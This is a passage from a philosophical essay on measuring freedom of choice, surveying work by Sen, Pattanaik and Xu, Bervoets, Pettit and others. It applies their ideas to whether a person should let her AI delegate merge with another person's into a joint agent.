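Measuring how different the options are is an obvious way to improve the ranking, but Van Hees shows that it is hard to do. He replaces Independence with a condition that takes distance into account. If two sets offer equal freedom and we add the same option to both, the set that was further from that option now offers more. If one set already offers more freedom, it still does after the addition as long as the new option is at least as far from it as from the other set. The natural measure of an option's distance from a set is its distance from the set's nearest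 member. Suppose Ana can go to Greece for one, two, three or four weeks, and the distance between two holidays is the difference in their length. The four-week holiday is then two weeks from the set containing the one-week and two-week holidays.

No choice implies that {1 week} ~ {4 weeks}. Adding the three-week holiday to both sets gives {1, 3} ≻ {3, 4}, because three weeks is further from one week than from four. Adding the two-week holiday to both then keeps the order the same, because two weeks is one week from the nearest member of either set. So {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}.

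Adding the same holidays in the opposite order gives a ranking that contradicts the previous result. The two-week holiday is further from four weeks than from one, so {2, 4} ≻ {1, 2}. The three-week holiday is then one week from the nearest member of either set, so {2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3}. Van Hees derives the same kind of contradiction for distance to the furthest member of a set. Both methods fail because they measure distance to only one member.

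Another approach is to measure how wide a range the options cover. Van Hees describes versions by Marlies Ahlert and Rosenbaum, and objects that they make everything between the extremes irrelevant. By these measures, people who may express only far-left and far-right opinions have as much freedom of speech as people who may also express any opinion in between. Ahlert accepts this conclusion, arguing that freedom of speech depends mainly on which extreme opinions are allowed. This is hard to believe about speech, and even harder to believe about holidays, because most people want a holiday somewhere between the extremes.

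### What a reasonable person might prefer

We can exclude useless options without relying on Ana's own tastes by asking what a reasonable person in her position might prefer, as Peter Jones and Robert Sugden suggested in 1982. They showed that this approach conflicts with No choice if we also want good additions to increase freedom and pointless ones to leave it unchanged. If someone can only hop home, permission to walk is a good addition, so {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}. If she can only walk, permission to hop is pointless, so {walk, hop} ~ {walk}. It follows that {walk} ≻ {hop}, but No choice implies that they tie. Gustafsson's puzzle about free insurance has much the same structure.

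Pattanaik and Xu developed the idea in 1998 with two rankings. The simpler one scores a set by the number of its options that at least one reasonable person would rank first. Hopping no longer counts if walking is available. But {hop} still scores one, the same as {walk, hop}, so by this ranking someone who could only hop gains no freedom when she is allowed to walk. Three dreadful jobs also still score three if each is the least bad for some reasonable person.

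The other ranking solves these problems by comparing the sets with each other. Before counting, we cross out any option if every reasonable person would prefer something in the other set. When we compare {hop} with {walk}, we cross out hopping, so {walk} wins by one to zero. Three excellent jobs beat three dreadful ones by three to zero.

Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, study a closely related method based on an idea of Puppe's. An option is essential in a set if removing it would reduce the freedom the set offers. The method compares sets A and B by counting how many of the essential options in their combined set each one contains. If every option is always essential, this is the same as counting options. If each set has only one essential option, the method is equivalent to indirect utility, the standard economic view that a set is as good as its best member.

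This definition doesn't tell us which options are essential. One way to decide is to call an option essential if some reasonable person would think it the best in the set. However, the method can then go round in circles. Puppe and Xu give an abstract example with six options, which we can turn into holidays. There is a perfect villa and three faulty ones: one has no pool, one is noisy and one is far from the beach. There is also a sailing trip and a city break. Suppose there are five reasonable sets of preferences:

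- Three kinds of people like villas best and disagree only about which fault is the least annoying.
- Sailors like sailing best, then villas, then the city break.
- City lovers like the city break best, then villas, then sailing.

When the three faulty villas are compared with a choice between sailing and the city break, each of the five holidays is the best for someone, so the villas win by three to two. When sailing and the city break are compared with the perfect villa, all three are again the best for someone, so sailing and the city break win by two to one. But the perfect villa beats the three faulty ones by one to zero, because everyone prefers it to them. So the faulty villas offer more freedom than sailing and the city break, which offer more than the perfect villa, which offers more than the faulty villas. Pattanaik and Xu's method of crossing out options gives the same three scores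 and the same circle.

Puppe and Xu prove that their method is transitive only if all options fit into a single order, with ties allowed, in which the essential options of any set are those tied for first place. The holidays don't fit into such an order, because sailing would have to tie with both the perfect villa and the faulty ones, yet the perfect villa would have to rank above the faulty ones. So the method gives consistent answers only if reasonable people's disagreements fit this unusually simple pattern, even though it considers many preferences in order to allow for real disagreement.

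### Effective freedom

A more cautious approach is to rank two sets only when all the preferences under consideration agree. Foster (2010), in *Notes on Effective Freedom*, says that set A offers at least as much effective freedom as set B if, for each preference, A contains an option at least as good as everything in B. The perfect villa therefore offers more effective freedom than the three faulty ones. Neither of these sets can be ranked against sailing and the city break, because villa lovers and sailors disagree. This approach avoids the circle but leaves many pairs of sets unranked.

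The ranking depends heavily on which preferences we include. If we include only one, effective freedom is the same as indirect utility. If we include every logically possible preference, A offers at least as much freedom as B only when A contains all of B, since some preference ranks any missing option first.

Foster also extends effective freedom so that it ranks every pair of sets. For each set, we count all the options, whether or not they are in it, that it can match or beat under every preference considered. Indirect utility and ordinary counting, the two rankings that seemed furthest apart, are both special cases of this method. It again gives indirect utility when we consider only one preference. When we consider every possible preference, a set can match only the options it contains, so the method simply counts those.

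The different methods give the following scores for the holidays:

| Method | Perfect villa alone | Three faulty villas | Sailing or city break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting options | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Counting groups of similar options | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Counting options that are best for someone | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Effective freedom, extended by counting | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The perfect villa scores four under the extended method because it can match itself and all three faulty villas. So the method ranks somebody whose only option is the perfect villa as freer than somebody who can choose between sailing and a city break. If the faulty villas didn't exist, the perfect villa would score one and rank below the other pair of options, which would score two. It is strange that the ranking of these two people's freedom should depend on holidays that neither of them can take.

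We also have to decide whose preferences to include. Foster motivates his approach with a graduate who isn't sure whether she would rather be a teacher or a civil engineer, and he compares it to Kreps's work on flexibility. If we include only the preferences Ana might turn out to have, effective freedom measures only protection against uncertainty, which a perfect joint agent would make unnecessary. If we include the preferences of other reasonable people, she can lose freedom even when her own tastes are certain. But then we need to explain why she should care that she can't take a sailing trip that somebody else would enjoy.

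### Combining freedom with preferences

Perhaps we could measure freedom and satisfaction separately and then combine them, rather than force quality into a measure of freedom. Sen suggested supplementing the criterion of freedom with information about preferences. In *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice*, Gravel finds a difficulty with this proposal.

A ranking based on both what sets contain and what a person prefers may not be transitive. Suppose one set offers more freedom than another if it contains everything in the other and something else. When neither set contains the other, we compare their best options according to Ana's preferences. She likes soup best, so {soup, salad} ties with {soup, bread}, and {soup, bread} ties with {soup, salad, pasta}. If the ranking were transitive, {soup, salad} would tie with {soup, salad, pasta}. But {soup, salad, pasta}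 ranks higher because it contains {soup, salad}.

Gravel proves, with some generality, that such a ranking is transitive only if the person always prefers a set that offers more freedom to one that offers less. Freedom then never conflicts with her preferences, and Gravel concludes that any value it has in the ranking must be instrumental. Without this restriction, only "better than" is transitive. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C, but the same doesn't hold for ties.

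This problem doesn't affect every way of combining the two, which makes it less serious for intrinsic value. Foster describes transitive combinations by Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu. One ranks sets by their best option and counts options only to break ties. Another counts first and uses the best option to break ties. These rankings can have ties without contradiction because they measure freedom by counting, which compares every pair of sets. A consistent ranking can therefore include freedom as a separate consideration, but these versions do so by treating two cars as just as much of a choice as a car and a train.

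### One excellent result

Suppose Ana's separate delegate would let her choose between five quite different results, the best of which is worth 4 to her. After a merger she can have only one result, worth 6. (Whether a merger really reduces her options like this is a further question.)

If we count options, whether all of them or only those of different kinds, she goes from five to one and has no freedom of choice left. No choice implies that she has exactly as little freedom as she would if her one result were terrible. Under indirect utility, she is better off and has lost nothing. Under effective freedom, the ranking depends on which preferences we include. If only her own preferences count, the merger is an improvement. If some reasonable person would prefer one of the results she has given up, effective freedom can't rank her old and new situations, though Foster's extension may rank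 either one higher.

So anyone who says that an excellent result leaves Ana just as free despite her lost options assumes that the quality of options is part of freedom. It seems clearer to say that she has less freedom of choice and a better result. None of these measures depends on why an option is missing. A career in football is equally unavailable to someone who is too slow and to someone excluded by a racist law, but only the second has a complaint against the state. Ana's count would also be the same whether she agreed to the merger or Ben arranged it without her knowledge.

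Even if everyone accepted counting options, we still wouldn't know whether she should merge. If she looks at results first and counts options only to break ties, she accepts the result worth 6, but would refuse one worth 4. If she counts options first, she refuses however good the result of merging is. Between these extremes, she might add the two, giving each option a weight w. Keeping her delegate is then worth 4 + 5w and merging is worth 6 + w, so she refuses if w is above 0.5.

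The theorem doesn't determine what w should be. Nor does it imply that five options offer five times as much freedom as one, since squaring the number of options leaves the ranking of sets unchanged. If freedom is measured by that square, she compares 4 + 25w with 6 + w and refuses if w is more than 1/12. The ranking of freedom alone is compatible with almost any answer to how much she would give up to keep her options, so we have to look at her choices between freedom and results.

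## Does a merger leave each person with fewer options?

The last example gave Ana five options before the merger and one after it, and assumed that she could have any of the five just by choosing it. But most of what a delegate handles involves other people. Ana can offer Ben her bicycle for 100, but she can't choose the outcome in which he buys it. What she can bring about depends on what Ben does, and a merger changes what both of them can do.

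### When the result depends on other people

Bervoets (2006), in *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context*, describes a man who walks in a forest every weekend to relax. A new law allows his neighbours to hunt there. He can still go for a walk, but now he might get shot. In another example, a country that had allowed doctors to practise only traditional medicine now lets them use modern medicine as well. Their patients may live longer, but they can't do anything they couldn't do before. If we count only a person's own options, neither the walker's freedom nor the patients' freedom has changed.

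We could try to fix this by describing the options more fully, so that a walk among hunters and a walk in a quiet forest are different options. Bervoets replies that if both were in the man's option set, he could choose between them and would therefore control his neighbours. The theorem about counting options has the same limitation, because it applies only to options that a person can pick at will.

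*Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2006) gives the example of a badly paid worker who is free to join a strike. Whether she gets a rise or loses her job may depend on how many others join. The paper contrasts her with a shopper in a large competitive market, who can buy anything she can afford without affecting prices. So the budget set, which Sen started with, is an unusually simple case.

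Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy (1996), in *Individual Freedom of Choice in a Social Setting*, studied how to rank the option sets of people who live in a society. Bervoets later ranked game forms instead of option sets. A game form lists the players, the actions each may choose, and the outcome of every combination of actions. It omits the players' preferences, and adding them turns it into a game.

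### Two walls

Suppose Ana and Ben each own a wall, side by side, and each can paint it white or blue. With Ana's wall first, the game form is:

| | Ben chooses white | Ben chooses blue |
|---|---|---|
| Ana chooses white | white, white | white, blue |
| Ana chooses blue | blue, white | blue, blue |

Neither Ana nor Ben can choose one of the four outcomes alone. If Ana chooses blue, she only ensures that the outcome is in the bottom row. A person can guarantee a set of outcomes if she has an action that keeps the result within that set whatever the others do. Ana can guarantee either row, and Ben can guarantee either column.

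Now their delegates merge. The joint agent can produce any of the four outcomes, and also a mural across both walls, which Ana and Ben couldn't have produced separately. It pursues their combined goal, and neither of them can instruct it alone. In the new game form, the joint agent has five actions and Ana has only one, which is to let it act. She can guarantee only that one of the five outcomes will happen.

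| What we count | Separate delegates | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes that could come about | 4 | 5 |
| Sets of outcomes Ana can choose between | 2 | 1 |
| Outcomes Ana can choose between, given what the others do | 2 | 1 |

The last row uses another measure that Pattanaik and Xu consider. If Ben chooses white, Ana can still have (white, white) or (blue, white), but if the joint agent chooses the mural, she can have only the mural.

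So freedom rises if we count what the pair can reach and falls if we count what each person can guarantee. But the pair probably doesn't gain an option in every merger. If Ana and Ben can still instruct the joint agent when they agree, then together they have five options instead of four. If the agent follows a fixed goal whatever they both say later, five things could still happen to their walls, but Ana and Ben can't choose among them, even together.

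### The best outcome and the safest one

Bervoets proves that two sets of axioms lead to two different rankings of game forms. The sets share two axioms. Under the first, if nobody has a choice, a person's freedom depends on how much she likes the only possible outcome. Under the second, giving a person an extra action leaves her freedom unchanged if she was already freer than she would be with that action alone.

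The two sets of axioms differ over other people's options. In one set, giving Ben more options never reduces Ana's freedom. Bervoets connects this with the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin, who held that he was only really free among other free people. Another axiom limits the benefit: if Ana is freer now than she would be if Ben could only do x, then letting Ben do x as well doesn't make her any freer. The only transitive ranking that satisfies all four axioms, which Bervoets calls Max, compares the best outcome for Ana in each game form.

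In the other set, giving Ben more options never increases Ana's freedom, as with the hunters. Here too, another axiom softens the principle. If Ana would be freer if Ben could only do x, then adding x to his options doesn't make her less free. The resulting ranking, MaxMin, is based on how good a result Ana can guarantee. It takes the worst outcome each of her actions could lead to and compares the best of these.

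Suppose Ana ranks the five outcomes like this, from best to worst:

1. the mural;
2. both walls blue;
3. her wall blue and Ben's white;
4. both walls white;
5. her wall white and Ben's blue.

With separate delegates, her best possible outcome is both walls blue, and by painting her wall blue she can guarantee nothing worse than the third outcome on her list. After the merger, her best possible outcome is the mural, but she can't rule out the fifth outcome. The merger therefore makes her freer by Max but less free by MaxMin.

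Bervoets thinks Max is hard to defend as a measure of freedom and MaxMin is more acceptable. He isn't satisfied with either, because each ranks a whole society by a single outcome. Each also treats other people's options as always helpful or always harmful, but free speech, for example, lets people both share ideas and insult each other.

MaxMin supports Ana's refusal only because the joint agent might paint the walls in the way she likes least. Bervoets ignores what the other players want, since he thinks a person's freedom shouldn't change just because her neighbours' preferences do. That is reasonable for neighbours, but Ana agreed to the joint agent's goal and may know what it will do. If it is certain to paint the mural, then the mural is also the worst possible outcome. The merger then ranks higher by MaxMin too, which would mean that Ana's objection was a worry about results.

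### Control and predictability

We can separate control from results by leaving out Ana's preferences as well. In *Freedom of Choice as Control over Outcomes*, Bervoets (2007) suggests counting the outcomes each of her actions leaves possible and using the lowest count as her score. Under this ranking, which he calls CardMin, a lower score means more control. Ana scores 2 with separate delegates, because either colour leaves two outcomes possible, and 5 after the merger.

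One of his axioms reverses Pattanaik and Xu's Some choice axiom. Under it, an action with two possible outcomes offers less control than an action with one, because someone else decides which of the two occurs. Under another, Ana's control stays the same when she gains actions that offer no more control than those she already has.

This makes CardMin less useful to Ana than it first appears. If the joint agent is certain to paint the mural, only one outcome is possible and she scores 1, which is better than the 2 she scored when she could choose a colour. Bervoets (2009) acknowledges a related problem in *An Axiomatic Approach to Predictability of Outcomes in an Interactive Setting*. If Ben's wall can only be white, Ana scores 1 whether she can choose between white and blue or has to have blue. He explains that CardMin measures how predictable the outcome is, not how much freedom of choice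 a person has. The paper also presents a second predictability ranking, based on the action that leaves the most outcomes open.

If Ana wants to say that she has lost something even when the joint agent is predictable and benevolent, she needs a measure of how much her own choice affects what happens. Rommeswinkel (2021), in *Measuring Freedom in Games*, uses mutual information, which is how much we learn about a person's outcome when we learn her strategy:

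control = H(outcome) − H(outcome given strategy),

where H is uncertainty, measured here in bits. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit.

Suppose we think Ana is equally likely to choose white or blue, and only the colour of her own wall counts as her outcome. Before the merger, we have one bit of uncertainty about the wall's colour, and learning her choice removes it, so she has one bit of control. If the joint agent will paint the mural whatever she does, she has zero bits of control.

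There are also cases in between. Say the joint agent asks Ana and Ben for a colour each, tosses a fair coin, and paints both walls in the winner's colour. If Ben is equally likely to ask for either colour, Ana's wall gets the colour she asked for with probability ¾. Knowing what she asked for reduces our uncertainty about her wall from 1 bit to about 0.81, so she has about 0.19 bits of control, even though she can't guarantee any colour.

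Pattanaik and Xu make a similar objection to measuring freedom by guarantees alone. They compare two game forms with three possible outcomes. In the first, the other player's action settles the outcome. In the second, whatever that player does, you have an action that leads to each of the three outcomes, but you don't know in advance which action leads to which. You therefore can't rule out any outcome in either game form. Measured by guarantees alone, you are equally free in both, although your choice affects the outcome only in the second.

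Rommeswinkel's measure also accounts for how people actually behave. His example is a bus in Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. By law, no passenger had to give up a seat to another, but drivers often told black passengers to do so, and those who refused risked arrest and losing their jobs. Only a handful of women refused. A list of everything black passengers could legally do, or could physically do, would make them look much freer than they were.

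If we are certain Ana will choose blue, the measure assigns her no control even before the merger, because we learn nothing when she chooses it. Rommeswinkel avoids this problem by applying his measure to roles in an institution, not to particular people. Her control therefore doesn't fall to zero just because a joint agent knows exactly what she wants. We have to ask how much control the merger gives anyone in her position, including people who would choose differently.

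### The liberal paradox

A merger may also override choices that most people regard as private. Sen showed how in 1970 with his liberal paradox, which concerns Pareto improvements (changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off). In his best-known example, as Pattanaik and Xu retell it, either of two people may read the only copy of a book. The admirer thinks it excellent. He would most like the critic to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. The critic thinks it terrible and would prefer nobody to read it, but she would rather read it herself than have him read it.

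Sen proposed a condition for having a right. If two outcomes differ only in something private to one person, and she prefers one, society must not choose the other when both are available. The admirer would rather read the book than have nobody read it, so his right excludes the outcome in which nobody reads it. The critic would rather nobody read it than read it herself, so her right excludes the outcome in which she reads it. The only remaining outcome is that the admirer reads it. Yet both would rather the critic read it than the admirer, so respecting their rights means rejecting a Pareto improvement.

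We can build the same conflict with the two walls. Suppose Ana and Ben now both value the mural at 0. Each values having a blue wall at 1 and having a white wall next door at 3.

| Ana's wall, Ben's wall | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| blue, blue | 1 | 1 |
| white, white | 3 | 3 |
| blue, white | 4 | 0 |
| white, blue | 0 | 4 |

If they choose separately, each picks blue, because it adds 1 to that person's payoff whatever the other does, and each ends up with 1. A joint agent that makes every possible Pareto improvement will never leave both walls blue, since both people prefer two white walls to two blue ones. If it gives them equal weight, it chooses white for both walls. Each person then has a white wall but would paint it blue if the other wall stayed white.

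This isn't yet a good reason to refuse, because Ana and Ben could have made the same exchange by treaty, each promising a white wall in return for the other's. Trading a right is one way of using it, and many people would trade the colour of a wall for something worth three times as much to them. But under a treaty Ana can decide which private matters to trade. The joint agent pursues a goal that includes all of Ben's preferences about her life, so it may trade her choice of clothes or reading against his without her ever considering the exchange.

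A weighted sum can also override Ana without a fair exchange. Suppose she stops caring about Ben's wall, while the other values stay the same. With equal weights, the joint agent now chooses white for her and blue for him, because 0 + 4 is the highest total. She gets 0, but would have had 1 with separate delegates. She might still agree to the merger if she gained enough from other decisions, but in this one Ben's wishes about her wall outweigh her own.

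### Rights as permission to act

Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) argue that Sen's condition often fails to capture what we mean by a right. Pattanaik and Xu describe their counterexample, in which two people each choose a white or a blue shirt. With the first person's shirt listed first, their preferences are:

| Rank | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Best | white, white | white, blue |
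| Second | blue, blue | blue, white |
| Third | white, blue | white, white |
| Worst | blue, white | blue, blue |

Neither person knows what the other wants, and each chooses white to avoid his own worst outcome. But the second person prefers (white, blue) to (white, white), and these outcomes differ only in the colour of his own shirt. By Sen's condition, society has violated his right to choose that colour, even though he chose it himself and nobody interfered.

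If both people instead aim for their favourite outcome, the first chooses white and the second chooses blue. The preferences and available shirts are the same as before, but the outcome is different. Both outcomes respect everyone's right to choose a shirt, so a rule that selects outcomes based on people's preferences can't fully describe that right.

The alternative is to describe rights with game forms. Ana's right to paint her wall then means that she may paint it white or blue and that other people may not stop her or punish her for it. After a merger, a joint agent could satisfy Sen's condition by always painting her wall the colour she prefers. But on the game-form account, she wouldn't have the right to choose the colour, because nothing she may do determines it.

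Such a right may include more than what a person can guarantee. Deb (2004), in *Rights as alternative game forms*, distinguishes three dimensions of rights (protocol, autonomy and power) and shows that a list of what people can guarantee captures all three if a certain condition holds.

The game-form account doesn't resolve the liberal paradox. Ana and Ben can exercise their rights perfectly and still end up with two blue walls when both would prefer white. Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini (1997), in *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes*, identify the properties of game forms that produce such conflicts under different assumptions about how people play.

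One way to avoid the conflict is to let people care about how an outcome comes about. Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992), in *Individual Rights and Social Evaluations*, consider each outcome together with the mechanism that produces it, much as Sen's comprehensive outcomes include the process. In the example where both people care about the wall next door, a merger raises Ana's result from 1 to 3. If she values choosing her own colour at more than 2, the merger makes her worse off.

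An example from Pattanaik and Xu suggests that Ana may have no complaint if the joint agent paints her wall exactly as she would have done. In their example, a new law gives women the right to go out without an escort, but one woman's husband will punish her if she does. If she stays at home because of the threat, he has violated her right. If she would have stayed at home anyway, they think he hasn't violated it, though he would if her wishes changed and his didn't. They are still uneasy about his plan to punish her.

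The wife has a right that her husband is prepared to violate, whereas Ana no longer has the right. If Ana agreed to the merger, nobody has wronged her, but she has still lost the right, just as someone who freely sells a house loses the right to paint its walls.

### Which options should Ana count?

If Ana wants to refuse a merger because it leaves her with fewer options, she has to count what she can settle by her own action. She can't count everything that might happen, because the mural would then give her one more option than before. She can't rely on MaxMin or CardMin either, because a benevolent and predictable joint agent scores well on both.

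For Ana's own wall, it is more plausible to count only the options she can get by asking. A bus driver may be able to go to any of twenty towns, but that doesn't give a passenger twenty destinations to choose from. Even if the driver happens to go where she wants, she didn't have the other nineteen options. The mural isn't an option for Ana, because the joint agent doesn't have to do what she asks.

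Guarantees are too strict a measure of freedom in general, however. Someone alone on an island can settle almost everything that human choices affect there, but she can't trade, marry or play in an orchestra. Nobody can guarantee these things alone, because they need somebody else's agreement, yet a life without the chance of them is much less free. The coin toss between Ana's colour and Ben's shows that being able to influence a shared decision also gives a person some freedom.

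Delegates mostly deal with matters that need other people's agreement. In Project Deal, a delegate selling a snowboard needed a buyer, so it couldn't guarantee a sale at any price. It could guarantee only that its principal kept the snowboard. In a bargain like this, the only thing Ana could decide alone was whether to walk away. That power may protect her from a bad deal, but it gives her very little choice among good ones.

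The loss of options is therefore a much better reason for her to keep control of her wall than to keep a separate delegate for bargaining with Ben. In the merger Dai described, the parties hand over all their assets, so she would have to give up both.

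## What is left to lose when an AI already decides for you?

In the example so far, Ana chooses the colour of her own wall. If she had a capable delegate, it would probably pick the colour, hire a painter and tell her when the job was done, and it would handle her pension and dental care in much the same way. One could then argue that she stopped choosing when she appointed the delegate, and that a merger only changes which AI chooses for her.

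Better delegates make this objection stronger. The better Ana's delegate is, the less often she has a reason to overrule it, and after ten years she may know too little about her pension to overrule it sensibly. In one version of her life, her own delegate picks her flat, doctor and holidays, and she never intervenes. In another, a joint agent makes the same choices. She makes none of these decisions in either version, so if the value lies in making decisions, the merger can't reduce it.

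A person who has happily let a delegate decide everything can't refuse a merger for the common reason that the joint agent will stop her deciding for herself. But she may also care whether what happens to her depends on what she wants, and whether she could take a decision back.

### Getting what you would have chosen

Sen thinks that people can be free without making the choice themselves. In his 1983 article "Liberty and Social Choice", he considers an unconscious patient who would have refused a treatment. Her doctors believe she is less likely to recover without it, but they respect her wishes and don't give it. Sen thinks they have served her liberty even though she controls nothing. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, quotes his conclusion that "to see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate". Sen also gives the example of police, who protect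 people from muggers without those people having to direct the patrols.

*Well-being, Agency and Freedom* (Sen 1985) distinguishes effective power from procedural control. Effective power means getting the result one would choose, whatever that is and whoever brings it about. Procedural control means bringing the result about by choosing it oneself. An unconscious patient has effective power without procedural control if her doctors give her whatever treatment she would choose.

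Once Ana leaves everything to a delegate, she is in much the same position. If a joint agent delivers what she would choose, r still equals c, so she keeps her effective power. She may even gain some if the joint agent is better than her delegate at getting her what she wants. The objection now seems to face a dilemma, because the merger leaves her freedom intact if freedom means effective power, and she had already given it to her delegate if freedom means procedural control.

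Sen objected to seeing liberty *exclusively* in terms of control, but he wouldn't have concluded that control is worthless. In his 1987 lecture, which uses neither term, he insists that "Doing x and choosing to do x are, in general, not equivalent".

The patient is also a special case, because effective power is all she can have. Suppose instead that she is awake, and her doctors stop asking what she wants because they can predict her answers perfectly. She gets the same treatment as if they had asked, but many patients would mind. Others would be relieved, and might have told the doctors to go ahead without asking. A patient who does that has delegated her decisions, but she can still say no or start asking questions again tomorrow.

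Even the unconscious patient may have more control than she seems to. In England, a valid advance refusal binds doctors as a refusal made at the time would. If she left one, she made the choice herself, only earlier. She has effective power alone only if she left no instruction and her doctors have to work out what she would have said.

Some of Sen's critics think he went wrong at the start. *Liberty, Preference, and Choice* (1985) argues that his 1983 defence fails and that his account of liberty is misleading. The game-form view of rights leads to a similar conclusion, because it defines a right by what a person may do, and the patient can't do anything. But even if we side with Sen and count effective power as freedom, we still have to ask what a person needs to have that power.

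### Kindly masters

Pettit, a political philosopher, agrees with Sen that other people can act on our preferences without making us less free. He was defending Sen against G. A. Cohen, who had accused Sen of an "athletic" picture of life in which people must achieve everything by their own efforts. On Pettit's reading, freedom requires only that a person's preference be decisive. Ana can then spend the summer beside a lake while her delegate handles everything, and be as free as someone who fills in her own forms.

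The patient also has to get what she wants *because* she wants it. If her doctors had withheld the treatment to save money, she would have got what she wanted only by luck. And her preference has to determine the outcome whatever she prefers. Otherwise a prisoner could become free just by learning to like his cell.

Pettit adds that a preference isn't really decisive if it depends on somebody's goodwill. He imagines an oil-rich ruler who, perhaps on a whim, gives his poor subjects food, teachers, medical care and subsidised helicopters. They can choose whether to use these things, and the ruler will probably keep providing them. Pettit thinks the subjects are much better off but still lack freedom, because nothing binds the ruler to continue. In a variation, the subjects can keep the gifts coming by fawning on the ruler and his family, which most of us find repellent.

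In *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, Qizilbash discusses Pettit's later example of Nora, from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Nora's husband lets her do almost anything she likes, and though he forbids her macaroons, she hides them in her skirts. According to Pettit, she still isn't free, because her husband could restrain her whenever he liked. This is the republican idea of freedom as non-domination, which holds that a person with a master is unfree even if the master is kind.

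Pettit's argument resembles the one about the prisoner: if a master's favour were enough for freedom, a servant could become free by learning to flatter him. That seems right, but Pettit's examples have a confounder. A ruler who acts on a whim may have a different whim next year, and subjects who have to flatter him are already doing something they would rather not do. However probable Pettit makes the ruler's generosity, it isn't certain, so someone who cares only about results can share our unease about the helicopters.

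Nora's own complaint to her husband, at the end of the play, is that he arranged everything to suit his tastes and that she came to share them, or pretended to. A delegate that has chosen Ana's music and friends for ten years could shape her tastes in the same way. Nora's remedy is to leave, and Ana has the same remedy as long as she can dismiss the delegate.

### Three ways of leaving the house

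Sen (2001), in *Reply*, did not accept that his view of freedom should become a republican one. As Qizilbash reports, he asks us to compare three situations of a disabled woman:

1. Nobody helps her, so she can't leave her house.
2. Volunteers always help her out of goodwill, so she can go out whenever she wants.
3. Well-paid servants have to obey her, so she can go out whenever she wants.

A republican will say that someone who needs help to go out isn't free to do so when she depends on volunteers, just as she isn't when nobody helps. Sen finds this far too coarse because it ignores what matters most to her, which is that she can get to the shops when volunteers help her and can't otherwise. He later complained that the republican view has a "single focus". He thinks freedom has several aspects, including the opportunities a person has and the process by which she gets them.

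Sen's own approach has the opposite weakness, because it treats the volunteers and the servants as equally good if they provide the same opportunities. Qizilbash suggests a repair, which is that if the woman values being able to respect herself, and depending on volunteers undermines this, then her opportunities do differ between the two situations. De Wispelaere and Casassas, in *A Life of One's Own*, defend a republican account of disability and find it close to the concerns of the disability rights movement, which suggests that philosophers are not the only people who worry about depending on goodwill.

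Part of this dispute is about the word "freedom", which Pettit admits is elastic and which he uses in a narrow sense for his own purposes. Both sides can agree that the volunteers make an enormous difference to the woman, and that servants she can command give her something more. The disagreement that matters to Ana is over how much more. On Sen's view, security against other people's whims is one good among several, and Ana could reasonably trade some of it for better results. Pettit is much less willing to trade it, and thinks it plausible that in normal circumstances we should never do so.

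### A delegate of one's own

If Ana can instruct her delegate and dismiss it, she passes Pettit's test easily. He accepts agents who follow a person's past instructions, and agents who act on their own guess about her preference but will lose their job if they guess badly. She doesn't have to watch them, as long as she would step in if the results stopped suiting her. Pettit calls this virtual control. *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* treats the difference between active and virtual control as independent of whether she or somebody else makes the choice.

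Even if Ana never overrules her delegate, its choices stand only because she lets them, so her preference is still decisive. She would lose that with a joint agent, whose choices would stand whether or not she allowed them. This answers the claim that she had nothing left to lose.

The answer assumes that she really can step in. If one company provides every delegate, she may already depend on its favour. If she has no idea whether her pension is well invested, her right to change it is of little use. But she can learn about pensions, ask a friend or have another delegate check the first. Pettit notes that independence from favour comes in degrees, and a neglected power to step in is usually easier to recover than one she has signed away.

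### Is a joint agent a master?

Domination, in Pettit's sense, means being exposed to someone who can interfere in your life without having to be guided by your interests. The oil-rich ruler is a master because he could stop giving whenever he liked. A joint agent with a fixed and verified goal has to be guided by Ana's interests, since they are part of the goal, so it is not a master in this sense, even though neither Ana nor Ben can instruct or dismiss it alone. *Republican Freedom and the Rule of Law* (List 2005) argues that the republican idea of freedom contains a rule-of-law requirement. An agent that can't depart from its goal might meet such a requirement better than any human official.

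Pettit's argument therefore applies mainly to whoever can alter the joint agent. Ana and Ben have a master only if someone, such as a company, can rewrite the agent's goal. They would then depend on that company's goodwill, however well it treated them.

People whose AI delegates have merged may lack decisive preferences even when they get what they want. Suppose Ana wants to leave her flat empty in August and values this at 4, while Ben wants his cousin to stay there and values that at 3. A joint agent that gives them equal weight leaves the flat empty, as Ana would have chosen. Then Ben's cousin loses his own home, and the stay becomes worth 5 to Ben. The joint agent now lets the cousin stay, though Ana's preference hasn't changed. Her own delegate would have kept the flat empty or asked Ben to offer her something for it. So even in the first case, Ana got her way partly because Ben valued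 the stay at less than 4.

Pettit says a preference is decisive only if it is sufficient in itself to settle the matter. By that standard, Ana's preference wasn't decisive even while she was getting what she wanted, because she depended on the size of Ben's wishes, though not on his goodwill.

We could design the joint agent so that Ana's wishes always settle what happens to her flat, but then it couldn't simply maximise a weighted sum. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that republican freedom runs into a version of Sen's liberal paradox, so it can block Pareto improvements, just as the right to choose a wall's colour did. The paper adds that restricting the preferences people may have does not easily solve the problem. This makes sense, since Pettit set out to reject a freedom that exists only for people with convenient wishes.

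In other matters, a shared agent does no harm. Pettit counts police protection as serving each citizen's freedom, even though nobody can personally command or dismiss the police. Almost everyone wants not to be mugged, and he assumes the police would have to change their ways if they stopped acting on that wish. If the joint agent repairs the drains under both houses, it acts on a preference Ana shares with Ben, so she loses little by not having her own drain agent. She loses more where her wishes are unusual or conflict with Ben's.

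### Obeying a law one helped to make

So far, a decision has counted as Ana's only if her own preference settles it. But perhaps people can also decide for themselves jointly. When a couple choose a house together, neither partner feels that somebody else decided where they live.

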